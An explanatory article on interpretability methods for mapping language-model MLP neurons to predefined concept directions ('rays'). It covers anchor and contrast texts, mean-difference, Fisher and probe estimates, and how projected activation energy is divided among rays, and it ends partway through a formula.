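# Mapping neurons to predefined concept directions with anchor texts

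## What a neuron-to-ray map is

A neuron-to-ray map is a table that links the neurons of a language model to a list of concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance. Each concept has a ray, which is a one-way direction in the space of the model's internal vectors. The map shows which of the chosen concepts are active when the model processes a word, and which neurons contribute to them. Suppose the list contains *medicine*, *law* and *anger*, and the model processes "The patient sued the hospital". At "sued", one would expect *law* to be active, perhaps with some *medicine* carried over from "patient". The researcher can use the map to check that guess, measure how active each concept is at that word, and identify the neurons that contribute to it.

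No published work on language models appears to use the term "neuron-to-ray map", but its parts have established names. The direction is called a concept vector, or a concept activation vector when it comes from a classifier trained on examples. Crediting an effect to single neurons is called neuron attribution. The "semantic rays" in 3D vision (*Semantic Ray* (2023)) and robot mapping (*RayFronts* (2025)) are unrelated, since they are rays through physical space.

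### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, and each of the model's layers in turn adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately.

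The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. A neuron compares the token's vector with a fixed pattern of weights and turns the match into one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, multiplied by that number. Write a_i(t) for the activation of neuron i on token t, and w_i for the fixed vector, its write vector. Constant terms aside, the output of the MLP layer on that token is

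m(t) = a_1(t) w_1 + a_2(t) w_2 + … + a_n(t) w_n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer, 3,072 in GPT-2. Only the activations depend on the text. The write vectors are the same for every text the model will ever read.

This way of writing the layer comes from work such as *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which also tested whether the separate terms mean anything. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in the 30 vocabulary tokens most promoted by each write vector in a random sample. In GPT-2, they tied 37% of those tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The summed outputs of whole layers were much harder to interpret. With the students'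 "stopwords and punctuation" labels set aside, the share was 11.8% in GPT-2 and 19.7% in the other model. These results are a fair reason to examine the terms separately, although much of what single neurons write also remained unexplained.

A neuron's activation can be negative in some MLPs. ReLU never goes below zero, but GPT-2's activation function dips slightly below it, and in the gated MLPs of many newer models, where the activation is a product of two numbers, it can be strongly negative. A negative activation pushes the residual stream against the neuron's write vector, so a neuron whose write vector points away from *law* can still add *law* to the residual stream on some tokens. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), follows a common convention and counts a neuron as having fired only when its activation is positive. A map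 built on that convention will miss such cases.

### Why a concept gets a ray

The search for concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction. When several features are present, the network's vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. The best-known evidence comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument is that a neuron measures how well its input matches a pattern of weights, so it can detect a concept that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a concept stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to recover.

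How much one should believe the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family", and the versions differ in which representations they count as the same. A neuron-to-ray map requires a fairly modest version, in which a concept is more strongly present the further a token's vector extends along the concept's direction.

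The direction is a ray rather than a whole line. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) define a ray as all the non-negative multiples of a vector v, {αv : α ≥ 0}, so a line through the origin contains two rays. They credit the idea of a concept's "ray representation" to earlier work by Park and colleagues. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also defines a linearly encoded concept in a one-sided way. Switching the concept on, with everything else unchanged, must always move the vector by a positive multiple of the same unit vector.

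The opposite ray sometimes has a related meaning. For example, if a ray leads from English to Spanish, its reverse leads from Spanish to English. But the opposite ray may also represent something unrelated. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to fit five features into two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network placed the four most important features on two lines, with two features pointing in opposite directions on each line. Anyone who measured the size of the activation along such a line but ignored its sign would confuse the two features.

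Other concepts do not fit on a ray. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variance takes six independent directions. Yet a linear probe, a regression that reads the count off along one direction, reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This should concern anyone who builds rays, because a single direction can predict a concept almost perfectly even when the model does not store the concept along a single direction.

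This is less of a problem when the concept is narrow enough. Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that each point on such a curve traces its own ray as its intensity changes, and that this ray has a fixed meaning. So although "position in the line" needs the subspace, "about 40 characters into the line" can have a ray.

### Why a dictionary of neurons will not do

A map of this kind is needed because neurons in language models rarely stand for just one concept, so a dictionary with one entry per neuron is not enough. Researchers call neurons that respond to several concepts polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and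 colleagues, 2026) estimated an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the layer, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models from Google and Alibaba. These counts are rough because they come from language-model agents that sorted descriptions of the texts that most activate each neuron into clusters, and some of the difference between models may be due to the sorting. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, even the neurons most salient for one concept consistently respond to others.

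The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlaps between these directions seldom cause problems as long as few concepts are present at once.

When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the tiny network of Elhage and colleagues fitted all five features into a plane, with their directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. A feature present at strength 1 therefore also reads as 0.31 along each of its two neighbours, and as −0.81 along the two directions further away. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, each neuron responds to at least four features however the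 pentagon is turned, because at most one of the five directions can be at right angles to a given axis. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states more generally that a network with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. With two neurons, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition to exclude codes whose neurons merely look polysemantic. For large models, the number of features is stronger evidence of superposition. Olah reports that Anthropic extracted 13 million features from one model with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions).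 He says these still left out the small San Francisco coffee shops the model evidently knew about, and he guesses that there were at least a hundred times more features.

Rays and neurons also belong to different spaces. The rays lie in the residual stream, where, as Elhage and colleagues explain, individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. The neurons are axes of the wider hidden space inside the MLP, where the axes are special because the activation function acts on each one separately. Each neuron's write vector connects the two spaces. A write vector is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to a given ray, so nearly every neuron adds or removes a little along nearly every ray, and an accurate map has to record how much.

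### The procedure in five steps

1. The researcher fixes the list of concepts and writes an anchor set for each one: short texts that express it. A contrast set goes with it, made of texts without the concept or with its opposite.
2. The researcher runs both sets through the model and computes one ray per concept, in the simplest case from the difference between their mean activations. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* gives truthfulness as an example: average the vectors of several true statements and subtract those of similar false ones.
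3. The researcher then runs ordinary text through the model and works out, token by token, how much activation energy (a squared magnitude) lies along each ray and which neurons put it there.
4. From the results over many tokens, the researcher assigns each neuron one ray, a share in several, or none.
5. Last come the checks. How much of the layer does the map account for? Does it survive a change of anchors, contexts or layer? Have the anchors themselves pulled a ray off course? And does the model's behaviour change as the map predicts when the researcher switches the assigned neurons off?

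The finished product might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Neuron | *medicine* | *law* | *anger* | Entry in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | *medicine* |
| 1047 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.02 | shared: *medicine*, *law* |
| 2590 | – | – | – | none |

The figures are shares of the neuron's combined output along the three rays, measured over a large sample of text. Dashes mark a neuron whose output along all three is too small to distinguish from chance. Neuron 2590 may be important to the model for something not on the list of concepts, such as grammar. The table doesn't show whether neuron 1047 is polysemantic or serves a single concept, such as medical negligence, that overlaps with two rays. To find which neurons contributed along *law* at the word "sued", the researcher uses the results of step 3, before they are summed over tokens.

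### Starting from concepts or from neurons

The procedure starts with concepts and then maps neurons to them. In much of the recent work on neurons, a researcher instead starts with a neuron, collects the texts that activate it most, and has a language model describe what they share. Feldhus and Kopf trace this approach to a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and then tested whether a model could predict a neuron's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Part of the trouble is surely that one description has to cover all the meanings of a polysemantic neuron, and newer methods allow several descriptions. Liu and colleagues write one for each cluster of strongly activating texts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's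 weight vector into several directions without running any texts, using the observation that vectors with one coherent meaning give extreme scores to a few vocabulary tokens.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method whose result resembles a neuron-to-ray map. The method passes the inputs that excite a neuron through a second model that places similar meanings close together, then gives the neuron the nearest label from a predefined set, or no label if none is near enough. This label depends on what excites the neuron, whereas a neuron-to-ray map classifies it by the vector it writes. For example, a neuron that responds to hospital scenes may write a vector that promotes legal terms, and a neuron-to-ray map would count it towards *law*.

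Starting from concepts makes neurons comparable, because every neuron is tested against the same list. It can also reveal a neuron that adds a little *law* on thousands of tokens, even if *law* never shows in the texts that activate it most. Dreyer and colleagues object to concept activation vectors and probes because a researcher with a fixed list finds only expected concepts and misses the rest of the model, which may interact with those concepts in unexpected ways. A neuron-to-ray map has the same limitation. The researcher can measure how much the map misses by counting the neurons without a ray and adding up the energy that no ray accounts for, but these measurements don't show what the missing part means.

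## Writing anchor texts and computing the rays

Every later step measures neurons against the rays, so an error in a ray affects the whole map. The usual method for computing a ray goes back to concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations on pictures showing a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures, and used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's vector. Subtracting one vector from another to get a concept direction is an older idea. Barenholtz points out in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) that researchers first did this with static word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur near it.

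Researchers who study language models often skip the classifier and use the difference between two means. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a physics network, describes this as the most common way to build a steering vector, which is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. Many researchers now replace random counterexamples with contrast texts written for the purpose, sometimes by a language model.

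### Choosing the concepts

Each concept needs a definition before anyone writes its anchor texts. "Cold" can mean a low temperature, an unfriendly manner or an illness, and anchor texts that mixed these meanings would produce a ray somewhere between their directions.

The rest of the list matters too if the researcher uses the other concepts as the contrast. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses eight emotions and subtracts the mean of the other seven. The two versions give the same direction. If μ_k is the mean for concept k, and μ is the mean over all K concepts with each counted equally, then

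μ_k − (mean of the other K − 1 concepts) = K/(K − 1) × (μ_k − μ)

so only the length differs.

Subtracting the mean of the list removes whatever the concepts share. In a list of emotions, the *sad* ray then points towards what distinguishes sadness from other emotions, and largely excludes what distinguishes emotional writing from a tax form. The subtraction can also make the rays for unrelated concepts point partly away from each other, especially when the list is short. If the means for K concepts have equal length and lie at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two rays after the subtraction is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.006 for 171 concepts but −0.5 for three. If the list were only *medicine*, *law* and *anger*, a neuron that writes only *law* would then appear to remove the other two. For a short list, it is safer to take the contrast texts from outside the list.

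### Words, sentences or stories

One-word anchors are the quickest to write and leave little room for accidental differences in phrasing, but a single word can be ambiguous. A sentence makes the intended sense clear and puts the concept in a situation. A story gives more varied evidence of the concept, but it also adds characters, places and a plot unrelated to it.

Sofroniew and colleagues used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote itself. For every emotion, it wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. The topics were the same for every emotion, so their effects should largely cancel out. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the emotion.

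Their prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so that the vector would reflect the emotion and not the word. Smaller models do not always follow this instruction. Barenholtz used stories from Ogunlana's replication, which gave the same prompt to the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ogunlana discarded 493 of 1,300 texts, nearly all because they named an emotion. Anyone who generates anchors this way should use a program to search them for the banned words.

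Stories that obey the ban still reveal the emotion through their other words. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each story, which ignores word order and context, and could still tell each of twelve emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. (AUC is the chance that a story with the emotion scores higher than a story without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) A *grief* ray computed from such stories might partly represent funeral vocabulary.

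Human writing is the other source of anchors. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses 7,417 comments that human annotators had labeled with exactly one emotion. These comments don't contain a language model's stock phrases, but a researcher has much less control over their topics and length.

### What to contrast them with

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, allows contrast texts that either express the opposite of the concept or are independent of it. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds with film reviews. One can compare "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", which has the opposite sentiment, or with "This film lasts two hours", which has none.

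The choice changes the ray. As an invented example, suppose a model has three separate directions: one for coldness, one for heat and one for temperature as a topic. On average, cold texts lie at (1, 0, 1), hot texts at (0, 1, 1), lukewarm texts at (0, 0, 1) and unrelated texts at (0, 0, 0). Subtracting each possible contrast from the cold texts and scaling to length 1 gives these rays:

| Contrast texts | *Coldness* ray | Reading on a hot text | Reading for a neuron that only suppresses heat |
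|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Hot | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lukewarm | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Lukewarm contrast texts for *coldness* avoid two errors. Unrelated contrasts leave the topic of temperature in the ray, so hot texts also score on *coldness*. Hot contrasts cancel the topic but add the absence of heat, so the map would assign *coldness* to a neuron that only suppresses heat.

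A real model may instead have a single temperature scale, with cold and hot at opposite ends. Hot and lukewarm contrasts would then give the same ray, but hot ones would be preferable because a larger gap between the two means makes the ray less sensitive to noise. For steering, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used conceptors, which are filters that retain several directions at different strengths. Conceptors fitted to opposing texts strengthened both ends of a scale more consistently than those fitted to texts with the concept present or absent. This result is weaker support for using opposites in a neuron-to-ray map, which counts only one side of the ray.

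Whatever the contrast, it helps to write one contrast text for each anchor and keep everything else the same, because a property that is equally common on both sides cancels. The formula doesn't use the pairing, since the mean of the anchors minus the mean of the contrasts equals the average difference within pairs. In one collection, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote two opposing and two neutral sentences on each sentiment or policy topic, which let them change the contrast without changing the topic.

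### An anchor set for coldness

The six pairs below take coldness to mean a low physical temperature.

| Anchor | Contrast | What the pair holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| The water in the lake was freezing. | The water in the lake was lukewarm. | The lake, the grammar and the topic of temperature |
| The thermometer on the porch read minus 20 Celsius. | The thermometer on the porch read plus 20 Celsius. | The instrument, the number and the unit |
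| Her fingers were numb and she could see her breath. | Her fingers were inky and she could see her desk. | The person, the body part and the sentence pattern |
| Snow had drifted against the door overnight, and the pipes had frozen. | Leaves had drifted against the door overnight, and the pipes had leaked. | The house, the time and the bad news |
| After the long run, the ice-cold lemonade was wonderful. | After the long run, the homemade lemonade was wonderful. | The drink, the thirst and the pleasure |
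| Could you shut the window? I'm shivering. | Could you shut the window? I'm recording. | The request, the speaker and the fact that there is a reason |

The six anchors differ as much as possible, so that they share little except coldness. One mentions coldness directly, one gives a measurement, and others only imply it. The set includes lemonade because coldness is unpleasant in most of the other anchors, which could shift the ray towards discomfort. The first two contrasts mention a mild temperature. The other four leave temperature out because details such as a shiver have no lukewarm equivalent, so a little of the general topic of temperature remains in the ray.

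These anchors still have flaws. Two are about winter weather, and the third pair swaps "breath" for "desk", which changes more than the temperature. Such flaws would have less effect in a larger set. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 100 pairs per concept, and the stability tests are used to determine how many are enough.

### Keeping some anchors back

The researcher should also set some pairs aside for testing. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 200 texts into almost any two groups, even if the labels are random. Success on the anchors used to compute a ray is therefore very weak evidence that the ray represents the concept.

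Holding back whole topics is better than holding back random texts, because a random split leaves near-copies of the test texts in the training set. Barenholtz held back the same 25 of 100 topics for every emotion. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues held back one whole group at a time, such as one of three review domains, and measured how much of the contrast in that group their conceptors captured. For sentiment, twenty directions fitted to the other domains covered 96.0% of the squared length of the new contrast in Qwen 2.5 3B, but only 42.7% in OLMo 3 7B. A single mean-difference line did 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points worse than twenty directions in the models' final layers. So a ray from film reviews may only partly match the same concept in restaurant reviews, and the mismatch will be much larger in some models than in others.

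For a map with many concepts, a natural test is whether held-back texts score highest on the ray for their own concept. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulation, scored 40 held-back stories per emotion against the directions for 23 emotions. The correct direction ranked 3.9th on average, compared with 12th by chance. The paper concludes from this that the directions distinguish the concepts used to build them, and makes no claim about human emotion.

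Another kind of test changes the concept while keeping the words almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues took a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous. The emotion readings changed with the dose. The same approach would work for *coldness*, using a sentence about a bath at 8, 18 or 38 degrees Celsius. A ray that responds mainly to wintry words should give similar readings at all three temperatures.

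### Choosing a layer and pooling over tokens

The researcher runs both sets of texts through the model and records the residual stream. For a neuron-to-ray map, it makes sense to record just after the MLP layer whose neurons the map will cover, because rays rotate from layer to layer. Practice varies when the layer can be chosen freely. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly report results from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose the midpoint in advance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* chooses the layer by validation on two datasets. It smooths each emotion's score over three neighbouring layers, then combines the average across emotions with the 25th percentile, so that a few easy emotions aren't enough to give a layer a high score. Each layer's final score is the lower of its scores on the two datasets.

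Each text now has one vector per token, and the researcher has to reduce these to one vector per text. There are three common ways:

- **The last token.** Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. All the coldness sentences end in a full stop, which keeps the identity of that token constant. The drawback is that the last token's vector also has to support the prediction of whatever comes next.
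- **The mean over tokens.** This reduces the influence of any single word, but it includes tokens that come before the concept appears. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore began at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
- **The tokens that carry the concept**, such as "freezing". This gives the strongest signal, especially in early layers, at the risk of producing a ray for the word. It also requires the researcher to decide which tokens count, and "she could see her breath" has no obvious candidate.

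Matched pairs can cancel out a shared opening. In the thermometer pair, everything up to "read" is identical, and later words cannot affect earlier activations, so those tokens have the same activations in both sentences. They drop out of the difference between the two means if both sentences have the same number of tokens. If one has 11 tokens and the other 12, the shared opening counts slightly more in the shorter sentence's mean, and a small part of it remains in the difference.

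A mean-pooled ray comes from averages over whole texts, but the map will later apply it to single tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues checked where in their stories the vectors were active, and found the strongest activation on the parts that express or imply the emotion. This result is reassuring, and the check is easy to repeat for any set of anchors.

### Why the contrast mean has to come off

A ray computed by simply averaging the anchors' vectors would hardly depend on the concept. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando et al., 2026) explains that activations are not centred at zero. Each activation is roughly the sum of a component common to all words and a component specific to the word's meaning, and the common component dominates comparisons between activations.

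In a hypothetical case where the common component has length 10, and two unrelated concepts such as *medicine* and *law* each add a component of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine between the two raw vectors is 100/101, or about 0.99. The two rays would point in almost the same direction, and any neuron that writes along the common component would count towards both concepts. Subtracting a contrast mean that contains the same common component reduces the cosine to 0.

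The contrast mean removes only what both sets share on average. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they ran emotionally neutral texts through the model, found the main directions in which the activations varied (enough to explain half the variance), and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them. If the columns of a matrix U are these directions, the cleaned version of an emotion vector d is d − UUᵀd.

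This step is optional. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without it, and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* warns that it may discard information about the concept itself. The result also depends on the neutral texts. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) notes that Sofroniew and colleagues did not publish theirs, so the replication had to build a substitute. The replication also keeps the uncleaned vectors for comparison, which seems sensible.

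Finally, the researcher divides the vector by its length, so that concepts with widely separated means do not get more energy just because their vectors are longer:

r_k = d_k / ‖d_k‖

The difference of means automatically points towards the concept, but methods based on principal components return a direction whose sign is arbitrary, so it may point away from the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that gives texts with the concept higher readings than texts without it.

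### Three ways to estimate the direction

Let μ₊ be the mean of the anchor vectors and μ₋ the mean of the contrast vectors. The simplest estimate is the difference of means:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

The Fisher direction, also called the whitened difference, takes into account how widely the texts scatter around their own means:

f = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the average of the two sets' covariance matrices, and I is the identity matrix. The small positive number λ is necessary because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which texts vary a lot for reasons other than the concept.

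A logistic probe is a classifier, so it is the closest of the three to the original concept activation vectors. It models the probability that a vector h comes from a text with the concept as

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + b)))

and fits v and b to the labelled texts. The ray is v scaled to length 1. The constant b sets a threshold for when the concept counts as present, which the difference of means does not supply.

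The three agree when texts scatter equally in all directions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues show that the difference of means and the Fisher direction also agree when μ₊ − μ₋ lies along one of the principal directions of the scatter. Otherwise these two differ. Suppose a concept moves the mean by (1, 1), and the variance within each set is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, perhaps because the first axis also varies with sentence length. With λ close to 0, the Fisher direction is (0.25, 1), about 31° away from the difference of means.

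In real models the gap ranges from negligible to large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference of means with a logistic probe, layer by layer, for two concepts. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 (an angle of about 37°) in Qwen. Honest and dishonest texts overlapped more in the Qwen model. According to the paper, this overlap makes the probe rotate its boundary to classify more texts correctly. A probe can do this because it learns from every activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a probe may separate the sets better when their means are a poor guide.

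The difference of means is the better default for a neuron-to-ray map. The map's main aim is to find the neurons that write the concept rather than to get the best separation, and the difference of means estimates the vector that the concept adds. The Fisher direction and the probe are tuned to detect the concept amid other variation, so they may put less weight on a noisy axis even when the concept lies partly along it. In the example above, a neuron that writes exactly (1, 1) would have only 74% of its energy along the Fisher direction.

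*Who Moved My Z Boson?* points out that large responses from single pairs can cancel in the difference of means. Checking each pair's difference along the ray will show this. If two of the six coldness pairs point backwards, the pairs do not all differ in the same way. A large angle between the difference of means and a probe is another reason to recheck the anchors.

### The one-word method

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses a recipe that needs almost no writing. To get a vector for "dust", he gave the model the request "Tell me about dust." and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, including "gondolas", "vinegar" and "patience", and subtracted their mean. If h(w) is the activation for word w and W is the set of baseline words, the vector is

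d(w) = h(w) − (1/100) Σ h(u), summed over the words u in W

The wording of the request and the position of the token are the same for every word, so their contribution should largely cancel. All concepts share the same baseline, so adding a concept to the list doesn't change the existing rays. Lindsey chose this method because contrasting pairs that evoke a concept indirectly are hard to control. Different models may represent different things at different tokens of the same prompt. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also computes concept vectors from nouns and a large set of baseline words.

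Wybitul and colleagues instead gave the model only the word itself, as if a user had typed it, and averaged over the word's own tokens. They were studying early layers, where information about a word has not yet spread to later positions.

An experiment by Lindsey gives some evidence that these vectors represent the intended concepts. He added them to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, the model reported an injected thought before writing the concept word, and correctly identified the concept, in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. The failures are hard to interpret, because the model can fail to report a vector even when it is correct. When Lindsey injected reversed vectors, the words the model named followed no visible pattern. He notes that a reversed vector has no obvious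 meaning, because the contrast is an average over many unrelated words. This supports counting only the positive side of a ray.

Wybitul and colleagues tested their vectors by generating images from them. They adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the activations it produced in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that processes both images and text, lined up with a word's vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals from layer 1. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer, and recognition fell sharply for most categories in layers 15 and 20. Some of those failures may come from the pixel adjustment rather than the vectors.

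The method works best as a quick first draft of a neuron-to-ray map. It uses only one prompt per concept, so nothing averages out the peculiarities of the word. For example, a request to hear about "cold" could evoke the illness. The baseline also needs checking, because Lindsey's list contains "glaciers" and "snowflakes", which would subtract a little of *coldness* from the *coldness* ray.

### SemRF and a fixed set of anchors

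The methods so far compute new rays at each layer, which makes layers hard to compare, because a reading may change when the ray has moved and the model's vector has not. *SemRF* (short for "semantic reference frame"; Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing the reference directions once and measuring every layer against them. Its anchors are vectors, not texts, and in the main example they come from the vocabulary. The embedding is the lookup table that holds each token's starting vector, and a second table, the unembedding, is used to score each token as a possible next word. The embedding vector of "law" could serve as an anchor for *law*.

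The researcher places K anchors side by side as the columns of a matrix E. A second matrix U, taken for instance from the unembedding, turns a residual-stream vector h into K coordinates:

z = Uᵀh

Each coordinate measures the evidence for one anchor. A vector belongs to the region of the anchor with the largest coordinate, and the margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest coordinates. If no coordinate is wrong by more than δ, the errors cannot change an assignment with a margin above 2δ.

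One of the two conditions Gu and colleagues set is that reading a vector built from known coordinates should return those coordinates, so UᵀE should be close to the identity matrix. Suppose two anchors of length 1 are 60° apart. Reading the first anchor with plain dot products then gives (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), a mismatch of 0.5. Reading it with the pseudo-inverse of E, which corrects for the overlap between the anchors, gives (1, 0).

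The other condition is that the anchors capture most of the vector. The projection residual is the length of the part of h outside the space spanned by the anchors, divided by the length of h. If h has length 5 and the part within that space has length 3, the part outside has length 4 and the residual is 0.8. Gu and colleagues interpret a large residual as a sign that the anchors miss active computation. They also prove that the mismatch and the size of the part outside the space limit the error in the coordinates.

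These results are theorems, and Gu and colleagues do not test SemRF on a trained model. Vocabulary anchors are also limited because a concept such as medical negligence has no token of its own. But the definition allows other anchors, so a researcher can use the rays from anchor texts as the columns of E. With plain dot products as the readout, the mismatch measures how much the rays overlap, and the residual measures how much of a token's vector lies outside all of them.

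## Splitting a token's activation energy among the rays

Once the rays are fixed, the researcher can measure the energy of each token's layer output m(t) along every ray and credit it to the neurons. Energy is squared length, which is used because the energies along perpendicular directions add up to the vector's total energy. For example, a vector with perpendicular components 3 and 4 has energy 9 + 16 = 25. Its length is 5, but the lengths of its components add up to 7.

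Leaving out the t, the energy of the layer output on one token is

‖m‖² = m·m

and its projected energy on ray k is

E_k = max(0, m·r_k)²

The dot product m·r_k measures how far the output extends along the ray. Setting negative values to zero before squaring ensures that outputs pointing away from the ray don't count toward it.

### Why the totals do not match

One would hope that the neurons' separate energies add up to the energy of the output, and that the projected energies divide it among the rays. In general, neither is true. Here is an invented example with two dimensions and three neurons, for the token "sued":

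| Neuron | Write vector | Activation | What it writes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 9 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | 4 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Sum | | | (2, 3) | 15 |

The separate energies add up to 15, but the output (2, 3) has energy 4 + 9 = 13. The difference comes from interference. Neuron 3 cancels a third of what neuron 1 writes along the first axis, and reinforces neuron 2 along the second. In general,

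‖m‖² = Σ a_i² ‖w_i‖² + 2 Σ a_i a_j (w_i·w_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of neurons. In the example, neurons 1 and 3 contribute −3 to it and neurons 2 and 3 contribute 2, so doubling gives −2. Each layer of GPT-2 has about 4.7 million such pairs, and they can matter far more than the neurons' own energies. If 100 neurons each write a vector of length 1 in the same direction, their separate energies add up to 100, but the output has an energy of 10,000.

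The rays cause a different problem, double counting. Suppose the ray for *medicine* is r_1 = (1, 0) and the ray for *law* is r_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The output extends 2 along *medicine* and 3.6 along *law*, so the projected energies are 4 and 12.96. They add up to 16.96, more than the output's total energy of 13, because the rays are only about 53° apart and part of the output counts towards both. Projected energy is still a good measure of how active one concept is, but it isn't a percentage of the output's energy unless the rays are perpendicular.

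*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the harm this can do with an activation that means "red apple". If the directions for "red" and "apple" overlap, subtracting everything that lies along "red" also removes part of "apple". In the 7B chat version of Meta's Llama 2, subtracting the full projection on a "harmful" direction lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 43.4% to 34.1%. The paper's method, which first estimates how much each of many concepts contributes, lowered it only to 37.1%. The smaller drop fits the double-counting explanation, although the two methods also removed different concepts.

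### Sharing out the overlap

To avoid counting energy twice, the researcher fits all the rays at once. Non-negative least squares finds the coefficients c_1, …, c_K, none of them below zero, that make

‖m − (c_1 r_1 + … + c_K r_K)‖²

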